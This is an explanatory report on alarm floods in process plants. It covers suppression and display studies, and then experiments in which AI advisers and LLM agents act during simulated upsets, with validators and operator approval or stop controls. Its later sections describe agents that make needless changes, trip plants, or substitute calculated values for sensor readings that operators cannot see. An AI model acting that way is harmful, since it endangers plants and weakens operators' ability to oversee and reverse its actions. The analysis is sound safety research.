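These measures don't stop every nuisance alarm. If a level sensor fails on Saturday and nobody can repair it until Monday, the operator can shelve its alarm. The alarm moves from the main list to a separate list of shelved alarms and returns automatically when a timer runs out. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate regards shelving as a last resort. Shelving also takes the operator a few seconds per alarm, so it is more useful for clearing the list on a quiet day than during an alarm flood.

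First-out indication preserves the beginning of the sequence, which staff at the plants Honeywell visited in the 1990s had wanted. The system groups alarms that tend to arrive together and marks the first one until somebody resets the group. After the pump failure, "motor stopped" would stay marked however many alarms followed. But the first alarm isn't always the cause. If a temperature alarm has a 60-second delay and a flow alarm has a 15-second delay, the flow alarm can sound first even though the temperature crossed its limit half a minute earlier.

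A fixed panel gives each critical alarm its own labelled tile in a permanent position. Older control rooms had walls of these tiles. The operator can recognise a lit tile by its position, and later alarms can't push it off the screen. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate asks for a similar set of "key alarms", including all the important safety alarms, that stays usable when the main list is overloaded. A panel with too many tiles becomes as hard to read as the list, so the choice of key alarms depends on good rationalisation.

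Most modern control rooms show alarms in a scrolling list. In a flood, an alarm can scroll off the screen before the operator reads it, and she won't notice if it later clears. In 2007 and 2008, ASM researchers compared the list with two other displays, using 45 volunteer operators from four plants at Sasol's synthetic fuels operation in Secunda, South Africa. Both new displays kept the list and added a panel of alarm icons above it for each equipment area. One arranged the icons along a timeline. All three displays let operators restrict the list to one area.

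After two hours of training, each operator faced six simulated floods of 8 to 10 minutes. The floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, but only about 30 of those were different alarms and the rest were repeats. The operators had to say where the problem was, which alarms were key and what was wrong, but they didn't have to control anything. Those who chose an area first and then read only its alarms generally did better, and this strategy helped more with the time line than with the plain list.

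Many operators went back to reading the whole list, even though the researchers had just trained them to do otherwise. Some thought they were doing better that way because they didn't know what they had missed, as the training had given them no feedback on their scores. Sasol later installed the time-line display in one control room for three months. All the operators at one console and half at the other chose to use it, and they asked to keep it.

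*Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) reports results from 24 certified operators in the same research programme. Operators who used the time-line display one area at a time responded to more process events, and made fewer false responses, than when they used the traditional list. The improvement came from the display and the strategy together, so it is hard to tell how much a plant would gain by changing the display alone, though the habits of the Sasol operators suggest the gain might be small.

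Software can also compare a flood with earlier ones. It stores the alarm sequences from past upsets along with their causes, and when a new flood begins, it looks for the most similar sequence. The comparison has to tolerate missing alarms and small changes of order, because the same fault rarely produces an identical sequence twice. If 20 of the first 25 alarms match last year's pump failure in nearly the same order, the operator has a likely cause to check within minutes. *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022) lists searching historical alarm data for sequences as a known way to handle floods. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021) uses a related method, a statistical model that infers an unseen cause from the alarms it produces.

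Flood matching is weakest when the plant has a new kind of upset, because the software may find no match or a misleading one that leads the operator to investigate the wrong fault. Engineers also have to update the stored sequences whenever they rationalise alarms or add state-based logic, since the same pump failure that once produced 331 alarms might now produce 29.

### The ethylene experiment

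The Center for Operator Performance, which had paid for the Louisiana experiments, also tested alarm design in a realistic upset. Team members describe the work in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021). The eleven participants were control-room operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, with experience ranging from several months to 30 years and averaging about 7. They used a detailed simulator of the cold section of the process, which they normally ran.

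Each run began with a trip of the propylene refrigeration compressor. The operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves, stopping pumps and burning off excess gas in the flare. One of the valves she tried to close stayed open, although her screen showed it as closed, and she had to discover this while dealing with the trip. The operators at Milford Haven had faced the reverse, a closed valve that appeared open.

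The operators worked with either the original alarms, about 250 in total, or state-based alarms, which reduced the number to about five. They also worked with or without "safe park", a program that carries out most of the routine steps of the shutdown. Safe park reduced an operator's control moves from about 120 to about 8. Each operator completed all four combinations on the same day in random order, with a different faulty valve each time. After each run, the operators rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The simulator recorded how much material went to the flare between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve.

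Safe park significantly reduced both workload and flaring. State-based alarms also made the work feel substantially easier, but the amount flared was about the same with five alarms as with 250.

The flaring total kept growing until the operator found the valve, so it partly reflects how long she took. If the short alarm list had helped her find the fault much sooner, less material should have gone to the flare. The list may not have helped because a valve that appears closed on the screen needn't raise its own alarm. She had to notice that flows or pressures didn't fit, which took time. Safe park gave her much more time to look by cutting her moves from 120 to 8. At an assumed ten seconds per move, that is 80 seconds of work instead of 20 minutes.

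Familiarity may explain part of the difference. The plant had introduced safe park about 20 years earlier, while reducing the alarms from a unit outage to five was new. The operators also knew in advance that the compressor would trip and that a valve would fail, so they were looking for a fault they might have missed on an ordinary night shift.

According to the magazine article, state-based alarms and upset automation together cut response time, workload and flaring by 35–70%. The drop in flaring can't be due to the alarms alone, because the article also describes flaring as about the same under both alarm designs.

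These results come from the magazine account, which covers two alarm designs and four runs per operator. The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), by Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, lists six scenarios and a third alarm design, in which engineers had rationalised the alarms but not made them state-based. According to its abstract, both alarm design and automation significantly affected workload and performance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the magazine, because the researchers used MANOVA, a statistical test that examines several outcomes together. A large change in workload could make the combined result significant even if flaring hardly changed.

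### What a 95% reduction in alarms can mean

Most reported successes in alarm management are reductions in the number of alarms. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (July 2026) reports that the Petromidia refinery brought its alarm rates within EEMUA's recommendations. Its operators had routinely faced alarm floods, chattering alarms and alarms that stayed on during normal running. Emerson's software showed engineers which alarms were most frequent, which sequences recurred and how the system behaved during start-ups and disturbances. The engineers used this information to check proposed changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression.

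The companies also say that operators became more effective, but the 95% figure measures only alarms. A few faulty instruments can produce most of a plant's alarms. ABB's *Alarms* describes an offshore installation where gas detectors, many of them failing, generated over 412,000 alarms in one month, or between nine and ten a minute. Repairing the detectors would greatly reduce the monthly count, but a compressor trip the next day could still cause as large a flood as before.

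Removing nuisance alarms is still worthwhile. According to Chemical Engineering Progress, operators stop relying on alarms when the false-alarm rate reaches 25%. On the offshore installation, someone had switched off the console's sounder as a nuisance, and it had stayed off for almost ten years. To check whether operators have also become better at handling upsets, a plant could run them through the same simulated upset before and after the change and time how long they take to find the fault.

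In a study published in 2019, researchers examined 15 control-room workplaces in several German industries and found that none met all the recommendations in the standards and research literature. The areas most in need of improvement included alarm prioritisation, operator training and allowance for how much one person can handle.

### When suppression hides the wrong alarm

Suppression can hide an important alarm. Suppose the alarm logic treats the reactor as shut down whenever the feed valve's signal shows that it is closed. A stopped reactor needs little cooling, so the logic suppresses the alarm for low cooling-water flow. If the valve is actually stuck half open, as in the ethylene experiment, reactant keeps flowing in and giving off heat. The cooling can then fail without the alarm that would have given the operator the first warning. Temporarily suppressing low-priority alarms can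 also hide an important alarm if someone has set its priority too low.

Leaving every alarm on also has dangers, because operators may switch alarms off themselves. In 2018, the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma blew out and the drilling rig caught fire. Both the day and night drillers had switched off the entire alarm system. According to IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), the system was poorly suited to different phases of the work, such as drilling and pulling pipe out of the well. It would have produced many non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout, which is probably why the drillers turned it off. Alarms that changed with the phase of work might have given them less reason to do so. US investigators doubted that the existing system would have alerted the driller to the blowout even if it had been on.

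Engineers can make the alarm logic less likely to misidentify the plant's state by requiring several signals to agree. The logic might treat the reactor as shut down only if the feed valve reads closed, a separate meter shows no feed flow and the temperature is falling. If the signals disagree, the logic should leave the alarms on. The high-temperature alarm should stay on in every state, because a hot reactor is dangerous even if the logic treats it as shut down.

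Operators should also still be able to view suppressed alarms. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate distinguishes suppression, which removes an alarm from the main displays but keeps it available in more detailed ones, from filtering, which makes it unavailable everywhere. It recommends against filtering. It also wants operators to practise with the suppression logic, preferably on a simulator, until they trust it. An operator who understands why the low-flow alarm is missing can check the flow herself when something seems odd.

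Shelved alarms also need supervision, because a temporary measure can easily last for years. Gas Processing News' *Best practices for proper alarm management* (2024) calls for a daily count of shelved and inhibited alarms, so that managers know what operators can't see. IEC 62682 has separate clauses on shelving highly managed alarms and on unauthorised suppression.

These safeguards are based mainly on engineering practice. The ethylene experiment is somewhat reassuring, because operators flared no more material when the system hid 245 of the 250 alarms, even though they had to find a false valve reading. But the alarm logic had correctly identified the compressor trip, and the operators were expecting a valve to fail. Operators would have no such warning if the alarm logic misidentified the state of the plant. IOGP concludes from Three Mile Island that a plant's safety shouldn't depend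 on an operator's response to an alarm. The reactor's SIS would still trip the plant if no alarm reached the operator.

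## Does AI advice help operators during an alarm flood?

Even when engineers have cut the cooling-water flood from 331 alarms to 29, the operator still has to work out what has failed and what to do first. AI software can do some of that work while she keeps control of the equipment. In an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant, AI advice made people significantly faster in two upsets with few alarms. In a third upset, which set off an alarm flood, the advice did not significantly improve the error rate or the consequences.

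AI software can advise operators by predicting an alarm, diagnosing its cause or proposing a response. If the cooling-water pump stops, the software might predict that the reactor will reach 85 °C in three minutes, identify the pump as the cause and propose cutting the reactor feed. Many products combine these functions, but they can get one right and another wrong. For example, they may correctly predict the temperature alarm but name the wrong cause.

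### Earlier warnings and faster diagnosis

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested alarm prediction with 61 chemical engineering students. The students watched a simulated refinery column that separates propane and similar gases from heavier hydrocarbons, and picked the cause of each fault from a list. In half of the tasks, the screen also showed which alarms would sound shortly. When a pump began to fail, for example, the warning of the first high-temperature alarm appeared at 10 seconds and the alarm itself at 24 seconds. On average, warnings appeared 28 seconds before the alarms.

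The average time to a diagnosis fell from 144 to 124 seconds, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.033, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100). Accuracy didn't improve. Students got full marks for the right cause and half marks for a wrong one in the right part of the column, and their average score went from 0.70 to 0.65, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that students reasoned as before because the warnings contained the same information as the alarms, only earlier.

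The strongest third of the students scored 0.94 with or without warnings, while the weakest third fell from 0.46 without them to 0.29 with them. The paper gives no significance test for that drop, but a rough calculation from its figures suggests it is borderline significant. If the drop is real, early warnings may lead people who don't know the process well to settle on a cause before later alarms can contradict it. An operator who did that might take over the wrong equipment.

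None of the faults produced more than eight alarms, so the experiment didn't include a flood. Predictions may help less in a flood, because most of the alarms still to come are consequences of a fault that has already happened. Once the cooling-water pump has stopped, for example, the operator has little need for software to predict that eight units will soon get hot.

### Honeywell's twelve-minute warnings

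A longer warning might let the operator prevent the flood. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant works within the company's DCS and warns operators of problems before they occur. TotalEnergies has tried it at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reports that the assistant forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. According to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*, these were dips in steam pressure that could have shut down a steam-driven compressor. Operators used the time to stop non-critical processes and kept the unit running.

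With another 12 minutes of warning, the operator in the reactor example would have 16 minutes to avoid a trip instead of 4, and the extra time would come while the control room was still quiet. Honeywell has since released the product commercially. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports a shorter average warning of 5–10 minutes in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, and says the assistant uses language models to analyse site data.

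None of these accounts gives the number of false warnings, the number of missed events or the length of the trials. If the software checked a unit every ten minutes for 90 days (12,960 checks) and wrongly predicted an event in 1% of those checks, it would produce about 130 false warnings alongside the five correct ones. To stay below the 25% false-alarm rate at which operators stop relying on alarms, it could give no more than one false warning in those 90 days.

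### How the formaldehyde experiment worked

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 volunteers equally among four groups. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the rest were staff who knew the process. After an hour of training, each participant spent an hour handling three upsets in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air.

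*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the displays each group used. The baseline group had procedures on paper and an alarm list in which every alarm was white. The priority group had the same paper procedures, but its alarms were coloured red, orange or yellow by priority. The screen group had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The AI group had everything the screen group had, plus a panel of AI advice.

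Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain how the advice worked. The software had a probabilistic model of the plant, which experts had built from their own knowledge and from physical equations. For each possible action *a*, it calculated an expected value:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *e*) × U(*a*, *h*)

Here P(*h* | *e*) is the probability of fault *h* given the current readings *e*, and U(*a*, *h*) is the value of action *a* if the fault is *h*. Suppose the readings indicate an 80% chance that the pressure controller has failed and a 20% chance that the nitrogen supply is lost. Adjusting the nitrogen valve by hand is worth 10 points if the controller has failed and nothing if the supply is lost, so its expected value is 8. Switching to the backup supply is worth 4 points if the controller has failed and 10 if the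 supply is lost, so its expected value is 5.2. The software would recommend adjusting the valve.

The panel then showed a shortened procedure for the likely fault, sometimes before the first alarm. If a step needed an exact value, such as a valve opening, a reinforcement-learning program calculated it. When that value fell outside the range the probabilistic model allowed, the panel showed only the range.

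Two of the upsets affected the methanol tank, and neither caused an alarm flood. Nitrogen keeps the tank's pressure up so that air can't get in and form a flammable mixture. In one upset, the automatic pressure control failed and participants had to control the nitrogen valve by hand. In the other, the nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow-starting backup while reducing the power of the methanol pump.

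The alarm flood came with the third upset, when a temperature controller failed in the section that recovers heat from the reactor's output. For 18 minutes, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the cooling system.

### What changed with and without a flood

The researchers analysed 87 participants, with 21 to 23 in each group. They compared each group with the one that had one feature fewer.

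| Added feature | Pressure control fails (no flood) | Nitrogen supply fails (no flood) | Temperature control fails (flood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | Fewer alarms (p = 0.033) | No significant difference | Lower error rate (p = 0.034) |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response (p = 0.029) | Fewer very good and very poor performances (p = 0.045) | No significant difference in error rate (p = 0.555) |
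| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, better consequences | No significant difference in error rate (p = 0.176) or consequences (p = 0.276) |

During the flood, participants made an error if they let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Prioritised alarms made this less likely, although the priority group received about as many alarms as the baseline group. The colours therefore seem to have helped by showing participants which alarms mattered. But this comparison involved 31 statistical tests, and the paper reports no correction for the one or two that would probably look significant by chance.

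The text also describes the priority group as slower and less accurate in the flood. For this upset, however, the researchers measured how long a participant kept the temperature under control (survival time) instead of response time. A longer time is therefore better, which fits the lower error rate. The accuracy result is also unclear, because the paper defines accuracy as a squared error, so a larger number should be worse, yet it treats "higher accuracy" as an advantage.

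The AI results have similar problems. The text reports faster recovery for the AI group in all three upsets, but the researchers didn't measure recovery in the flood. A summary table marks the group's response time in the flood as significantly different, but the detailed results give p = 0.06. The paper's two statistical models also rank the groups differently.

| Estimated chance of success in the flood | Baseline | Priority | Screen | AI |
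|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The paper's conclusion relies on the Bayesian network, which favours prioritised alarms with paper procedures. The logistic regression instead gives the AI group the best chance, but it uses a single coefficient for the type of support in all three upsets, so it can't easily represent a tool that helps when alarms are few and stops helping in a flood. The Bayesian network is probably the better guide, but neither model makes up for the small groups.

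### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

With 21 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If 36% of the screen group succeeded in the flood, the success rate with AI advice would have had to be about 77% for an 80% chance of a significant result. The researchers would have missed an improvement from 36% to 56% about three times in four.

Besides having more alarms, the flood upset affected a different part of the plant from the other upsets, and nobody in the control room could repair the fault. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the manual control for the cooling water had also failed. Even perfect advice might have helped less there than in the tank upsets. To isolate the effect of the flood, researchers would need to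 run the same fault with and without the extra alarms.

The experimenters also interrupted participants to ask what they understood and planned to do. Many participants got the first question around the sixth minute, but the AI group got it as early as the second minute because its advice arrived sooner. Some participants found the questions intrusive when they were short of time or facing many alarms.

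### What participants did with the advice

Several participants didn't immediately notice the AI's suggestion, and some skipped important steps when they followed it. During the flood, a supervisor advised those who called to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of the participants focused only on that alarm. If people keep answering other alarms after a supervisor has told them which one matters, a panel on the screen may not keep them focused on it either.

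Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's advice. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Others used it only when they had no time to read a full procedure. Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the advice until the operator asks for it. That would reduce clutter, but it might lose some of the speed the AI group gained from early advice in the tank upsets.

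Abbas and colleagues compared 47 students with and without AI advice. These students appear to be largely the same people as the screen and AI groups, so the study isn't an independent confirmation. Averaged over the three upsets, students with AI were faster and more accurate, but the consequences were about the same with and without it. In the alarm flood, their accuracy fell and they reported a higher workload.

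The reinforcement-learning program may have added to that workload. The cooling values it recommended for controlling the reactor's temperature kept swinging up and down, so participants had to keep changing the setting while alarms arrived. Copying a new value every few seconds is about as much work as controlling the loop by hand.

The paper's abstract reports that the advice improved situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. But the results show lower scores for the AI group. If the lower scores are correct, an operator who relies on the advice may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

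### When the diagnosis is wrong

Language models can explain a fault in plain words but may identify the wrong equipment. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions linking equipment failures to sensor readings. The questions covered ten types of equipment, including pumps, compressors and turbines.

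Qwen2.5-7B answered 55% of 534 test questions correctly, compared with about 28% for random guessing. Further training on similar questions raised its score to 88%. When the researchers then reworded the questions, shuffled the options and added more tempting wrong answers, the trained model's score fell to 41–43%. Today's leading models are far stronger, so these figures don't show how often they would make mistakes. But the results show that a model can score well on familiar questions and still fail when the wording changes, as the wording would when an operator describes a fault in her own words.

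A wrong diagnosis costs the operator time even if she catches it. Suppose she needs *c* minutes to check the AI's suggestion and *d* minutes to find the cause herself, and the AI is right with probability *q*. If her check always reveals a mistake, the average time with AI is

*c* + (1 − *q*) × *d*

If an operator takes one minute to check the AI's diagnosis and three to diagnose the fault herself, an AI that is right 88% of the time reduces the average diagnosis time from 3 minutes to about 1.4. At 41%, the average is nearly 2.8 minutes, so the AI saves almost no time. Whenever the AI is wrong, she needs 4 minutes to reach a diagnosis. The reactor's operator has only 4 minutes to avoid a trip, so she would have no time left to act.

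### How AI alerts add to a flood

Correct AI messages also take time to read. With the 80% workload ceiling, an operator has about 480 seconds in every ten minutes for alarms. If the AI posts one message for each of the eight overheating units and she spends 49 seconds on each message, they take 392 seconds and leave her 88, which is not enough for two ordinary alarms. In the formaldehyde experiment, the AI panel prompted participants to acknowledge its suggestions and blinked whenever the advice changed. In a fast-moving upset, the advice could change often.

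False predictions add a different kind of work, because an operator would look for a problem that never occurs. Adhitya and colleagues put predicted and real alarms in one list, where each real alarm replaced its prediction when it sounded, so a correct prediction left no extra line.

Plants can limit this burden by rationalising AI alerts like other alarms and counting them towards the alarm rate. During a flood, the software could show one diagnosis and update it instead of posting a message for every unit. These measures follow from ordinary alarm practice, but none of the experiments above tested them.

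The operator also needs to see which readings the AI used. A drifting thermometer can trigger an alarm, a false prediction, a wrong diagnosis and a harmful proposal. These may look like four pieces of evidence that agree, although they all come from the same bad sensor. If the screen names the thermometer, she can check it against a separate instrument before she acts.

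## If AI acts during an upset, can an operator still override it?

The AI in the formaldehyde experiment only gave advice, so participants could override it by ignoring its panel. Vendors and researchers are now testing AI that carries out the response itself, so an operator who disagrees has to stop it while the upset continues. In simulations, such AI has prevented most plant shutdowns but caused a few others. None of those simulations included a human operator who could step in.

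### Experion Cognition at Ruwais

Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June, after a proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The platform's AI agents can act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal conditions. Borouge says the trial ran in live production and that the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20% and cut downtime by 20%. Neither company says how many upsets the agents handled, which actions they took on their own or how often an operator stopped them.

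Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes three kinds of agent. One looks for frozen or drifting sensors whose readings are still within normal limits, so no alarm sounds. Another uses machine learning to spot unusual patterns across connected equipment, and a third applies fixed rules. Before an upset, a small language model turns the plant's written procedures into step-by-step instructions, and the plant's experts check each response before operators can use it. According to Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026), the system can guide the operator through a response or carry out approved actions itself.

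The clearest public description of how an operator can stop the AI comes from Honeywell's Graeme Laycock in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026). He says users can pause the system, review its proposed actions and decide whether to let it act. Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) describes an earlier version that listed the agents on one side of the screen and asked the user to confirm an action. Neither article explains whether pausing one agent pauses the others, whether the pause lasts when a new alarm arrives, or what happens to changes the agents have already made.

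The last of these gaps could be serious because the system can, on its own, replace a drifted sensor reading with a calculated value. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 85 °C, and an agent classifies the reading as drifted and substitutes a calculated 80 °C. This prevents a false alarm if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, the reactor is overheating while the cooling loop and the operator's screen both receive a normal reading. Pausing the agent may leave the false value in place, in which case the operator would have to find the substitution and reverse it.

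The SIS should still trip the reactor, since Honeywell says that Experion has no access to the safety controller by default.

### A reasoning model runs a simulated upset

Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, gave a language model more freedom than Honeywell describes, but only in simulation. The model chose its response to each upset from a fixed menu. The test plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare control methods. It shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure or temperature gets too high, or if one of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

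A new alarm triggers the model, which also runs a routine check every two hours. Software first prepares a summary of the plant for the model, listing the active alarms, how far each variable is from its trip limit and how soon it will reach that limit at the present rate, which valves are fully open or shut, and which readings disagree with each other. During an alarm flood, the software shortens the summary by dropping low-priority items. An important alarm wrongly given a low priority could therefore be hidden from both the model and the operator.

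The model can try out an action on a simulator before it answers. It then returns one action and one diagnosis from a list of twelve. It may change a setpoint within limits, switch on one of two protective control schemes that engineers have already built, start one of four prepared procedures such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It can't move a valve directly.

A separate program, the validator, checks that the model's proposed change is within the permitted range and that the model hasn't acted too often. For setpoint changes and protective schemes, it also simulates the next six hours with and without the action, and rejects the action if it would cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid. The model may revise a rejected proposal once. An accepted action takes effect three minutes after the call.

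Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, for 39 episodes of up to 48 hours. Under basic regulatory control, the plant stayed within its limits in 24 episodes and tripped in the other 15. The best configuration, Claude Sonnet-5 with a large allowance for reasoning, kept the plant within its limits in all 39. So did the plant's full conventional control system, which has both protective schemes permanently switched on.

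That last result makes the model's success less surprising, because Alhazmi had disabled the two schemes in the basic version and the model could rescue the plant by switching them back on. A fixed table of rules, such as cutting production when pressure becomes critical, also kept the plant running in the 15 dangerous episodes. The model was much better at explaining the upset. It named the true cause at some point in all 15 episodes, while the rule table did so in two, but the model also often gave wrong diagnoses. A correct explanation would help an operator decide whether to intervene, but Alhazmi didn't compare the model with human operators or test it alongside them.

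Across the four model configurations, there were 3 trips in 156 episodes. In one, Sonnet-5 with less reasoning misdiagnosed a change in the feed's composition as a sticking valve. GLM-5.2 caused the other two. In one scenario it acted when the plant would have recovered by itself, and in another it abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

The model acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no intervention. Only one of those 42 ended in a trip, so an operator would see the system make many needless changes without harm. She might then stop watching closely, even though the harmful intervention would begin much like the others.

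The model also had plenty of time in the simulated plant. In one scenario, the alarm came at 2.9 hours and the plant under basic control tripped at about 6 hours. The hypothetical reactor in earlier sections leaves only 4 minutes to avoid a trip, and a three-minute delay would use most of that. Alhazmi also set a minimum of 15 minutes between calls. If the cooling-water pump's alarm triggered a call to the model at minute 0, the reactor's alarm at minute 6 couldn't trigger another until minute 15, a minute after the SIS had tripped the plant. Engineers could choose shorter intervals for a faster plant, but the model would then act more often and leave the operator less time to follow each action.

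### How much does the validator help?

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes with the best configuration and no validator, and the plant again stayed within its limits every time. In the original run, the validator had rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a permitted limit. It rejected more proposals from the weaker configurations, as many as 27 from GLM-5.2, but Alhazmi didn't test those configurations without it.

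*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes symbolic checks, which validate an AI's proposal against a description of the plant, from simulations of the proposal's effects. If the AI proposes lowering the reactor's setpoint to 78 °C, a symbolic check can confirm that the loop exists and that 78 is within its permitted range. A simulation can show that the reactor will never reach 78 °C because the cooling valve is already fully open.

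*OperAItor*, by Vyas and Mercangöz, compares several validators on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and purifies it in a distillation column. The AI agents could change setpoints, adjust production, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment. The researchers ran 20 fault scenarios, including failed pumps, leaks and misleading sensors. Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows how many times it stopped when agents responded to new alarms and other signs of a fault.

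| Check on the agent's proposal | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond whether the command was possible | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same language model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| The same rules plus a 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

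For the first three models, most of the benefit came from having an agent at all. With validation, 5 to 8 stops remained, compared with 7 without it. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. The rules seem to have helped Llama, the smallest model, much more. When a single pump failed, Llama started the standby within 2.5 minutes with the rules but did nothing without them. The rules may have worked partly because having to set out its evidence and procedure prompted the model to act.

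Validation also seemed to matter more when the agent acted repeatedly. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped in 9 scenarios without validation, 5 with the simulation or the rules, and 11 when the model reviewed its own proposals in a second call. A model reviewing its own work may repeat the mistake that produced the proposal.

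These simulations were unusually favourable to the validators, because they used an exact copy of the simulated plant. The simulated plant also paused while the agents computed their decisions. Mistral with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds per decision. When the column's reflux pump failed, the plant stopped 414 seconds after the fault. In real time, an average decision would have left nine seconds for the pump to start and take effect, even if the software had detected the fault instantly. GPT-5 nano needed only 8 seconds without validation and 118 with the simulation check. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of the four tested.

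In four scenarios, the condenser at the top of the column lost most of its cooling, and the researchers found no single action the agents were permitted to take that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination might have worked, but the best option in their search was to escalate. When only the cooling failed, the plant stopped about 13 minutes later. If an agent spends six of those minutes on proposals that can't work, the operator has only about seven left to deal with the problem. An agent should therefore hand over as soon as its checks find no workable action, and tell the operator what it has already tried.

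### Approving each action or keeping a stop

A plant can require an operator to approve every AI action, or let the AI act within fixed limits while the operator can still stop it. CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions under either arrangement. In both simulations, the models could not control the separate protective trips.

Approval is most useful when the operator has information the AI lacks. Suppose a technician has his hands in the standby pump, but nobody has entered the work in the control system, so the AI treats the pump as available and proposes starting it. An operator who has just spoken to the technician can refuse. A stop button would be useless here because the pump starts within a second or two. If she is unsure about the AI, she can also withhold approval and its proposal will have no effect, but the original upset continues in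 the meantime.

But people can approve actions they should have refused. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either between goals within the instruction or in the way the aircraft's automation proposed to carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to block the automation. They were worst at detecting problems in how the automation would carry out the instruction. A plant operator faces a similar task when an AI proposes an unsuitable way to reach a reasonable goal, such as cooling the reactor.

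An alarm flood would add to the time pressure. If the AI makes one proposal every five minutes for each of the eight overheating units, the operator gets 16 in ten minutes. Reviewing them at an assumed 30 seconds each takes 480 seconds, which is all the time she has under the 80% workload ceiling and leaves none for alarms. If she approves each proposal in five seconds, she needs only 80 seconds, but she can hardly check anything. The record would show that a person approved each action, even though nobody had really examined it.

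A proposal also becomes less reliable the longer it waits. A production cut that was right at 10:00 may be wrong by 10:04 if a pump has restarted or another unit has tripped. Proposals should therefore expire, and the validator should recheck them when the operator accepts them.

Bounded authority avoids the queue by letting the AI start a standby pump, for example, while the operator is busy with another unit. This is valuable when a plant has only seven minutes before it stops. The success of the safe-park program in the ethylene experiment partly supports bounded authority, but that program followed a fixed sequence, so the operators had no reason to wonder what it would do next.

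With bounded authority, the operator's stop helps only if she notices a mistake in time. In one *OperAItor* scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column began to leak. An agent without validation lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the control loop drew off liquid even faster. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. If the agent acted two minutes into the leak and the operator needed four minutes to restore the level, she would have had 13 − 2 − 4 = 7 minutes to notice the wrong setpoint and decide to reverse it. That might be enough on a quiet shift, but during an alarm flood she might not be following the drum at all, since people can actively follow only three to five things at once, according to Honeywell's Colin Hams.

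An agent's actions can also cause harm after a fault has been repaired. In another scenario, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor lost most of its capacity. Agents with no validator, or with only a second call to the model as a check, kept cutting production and changing the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running through the fault, but these changes drained the drum at the top of the column. The plant then stopped about 50 to 60 minutes after the repair, by which time an operator would probably have relaxed.

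### When every action is permitted but the result is a trip

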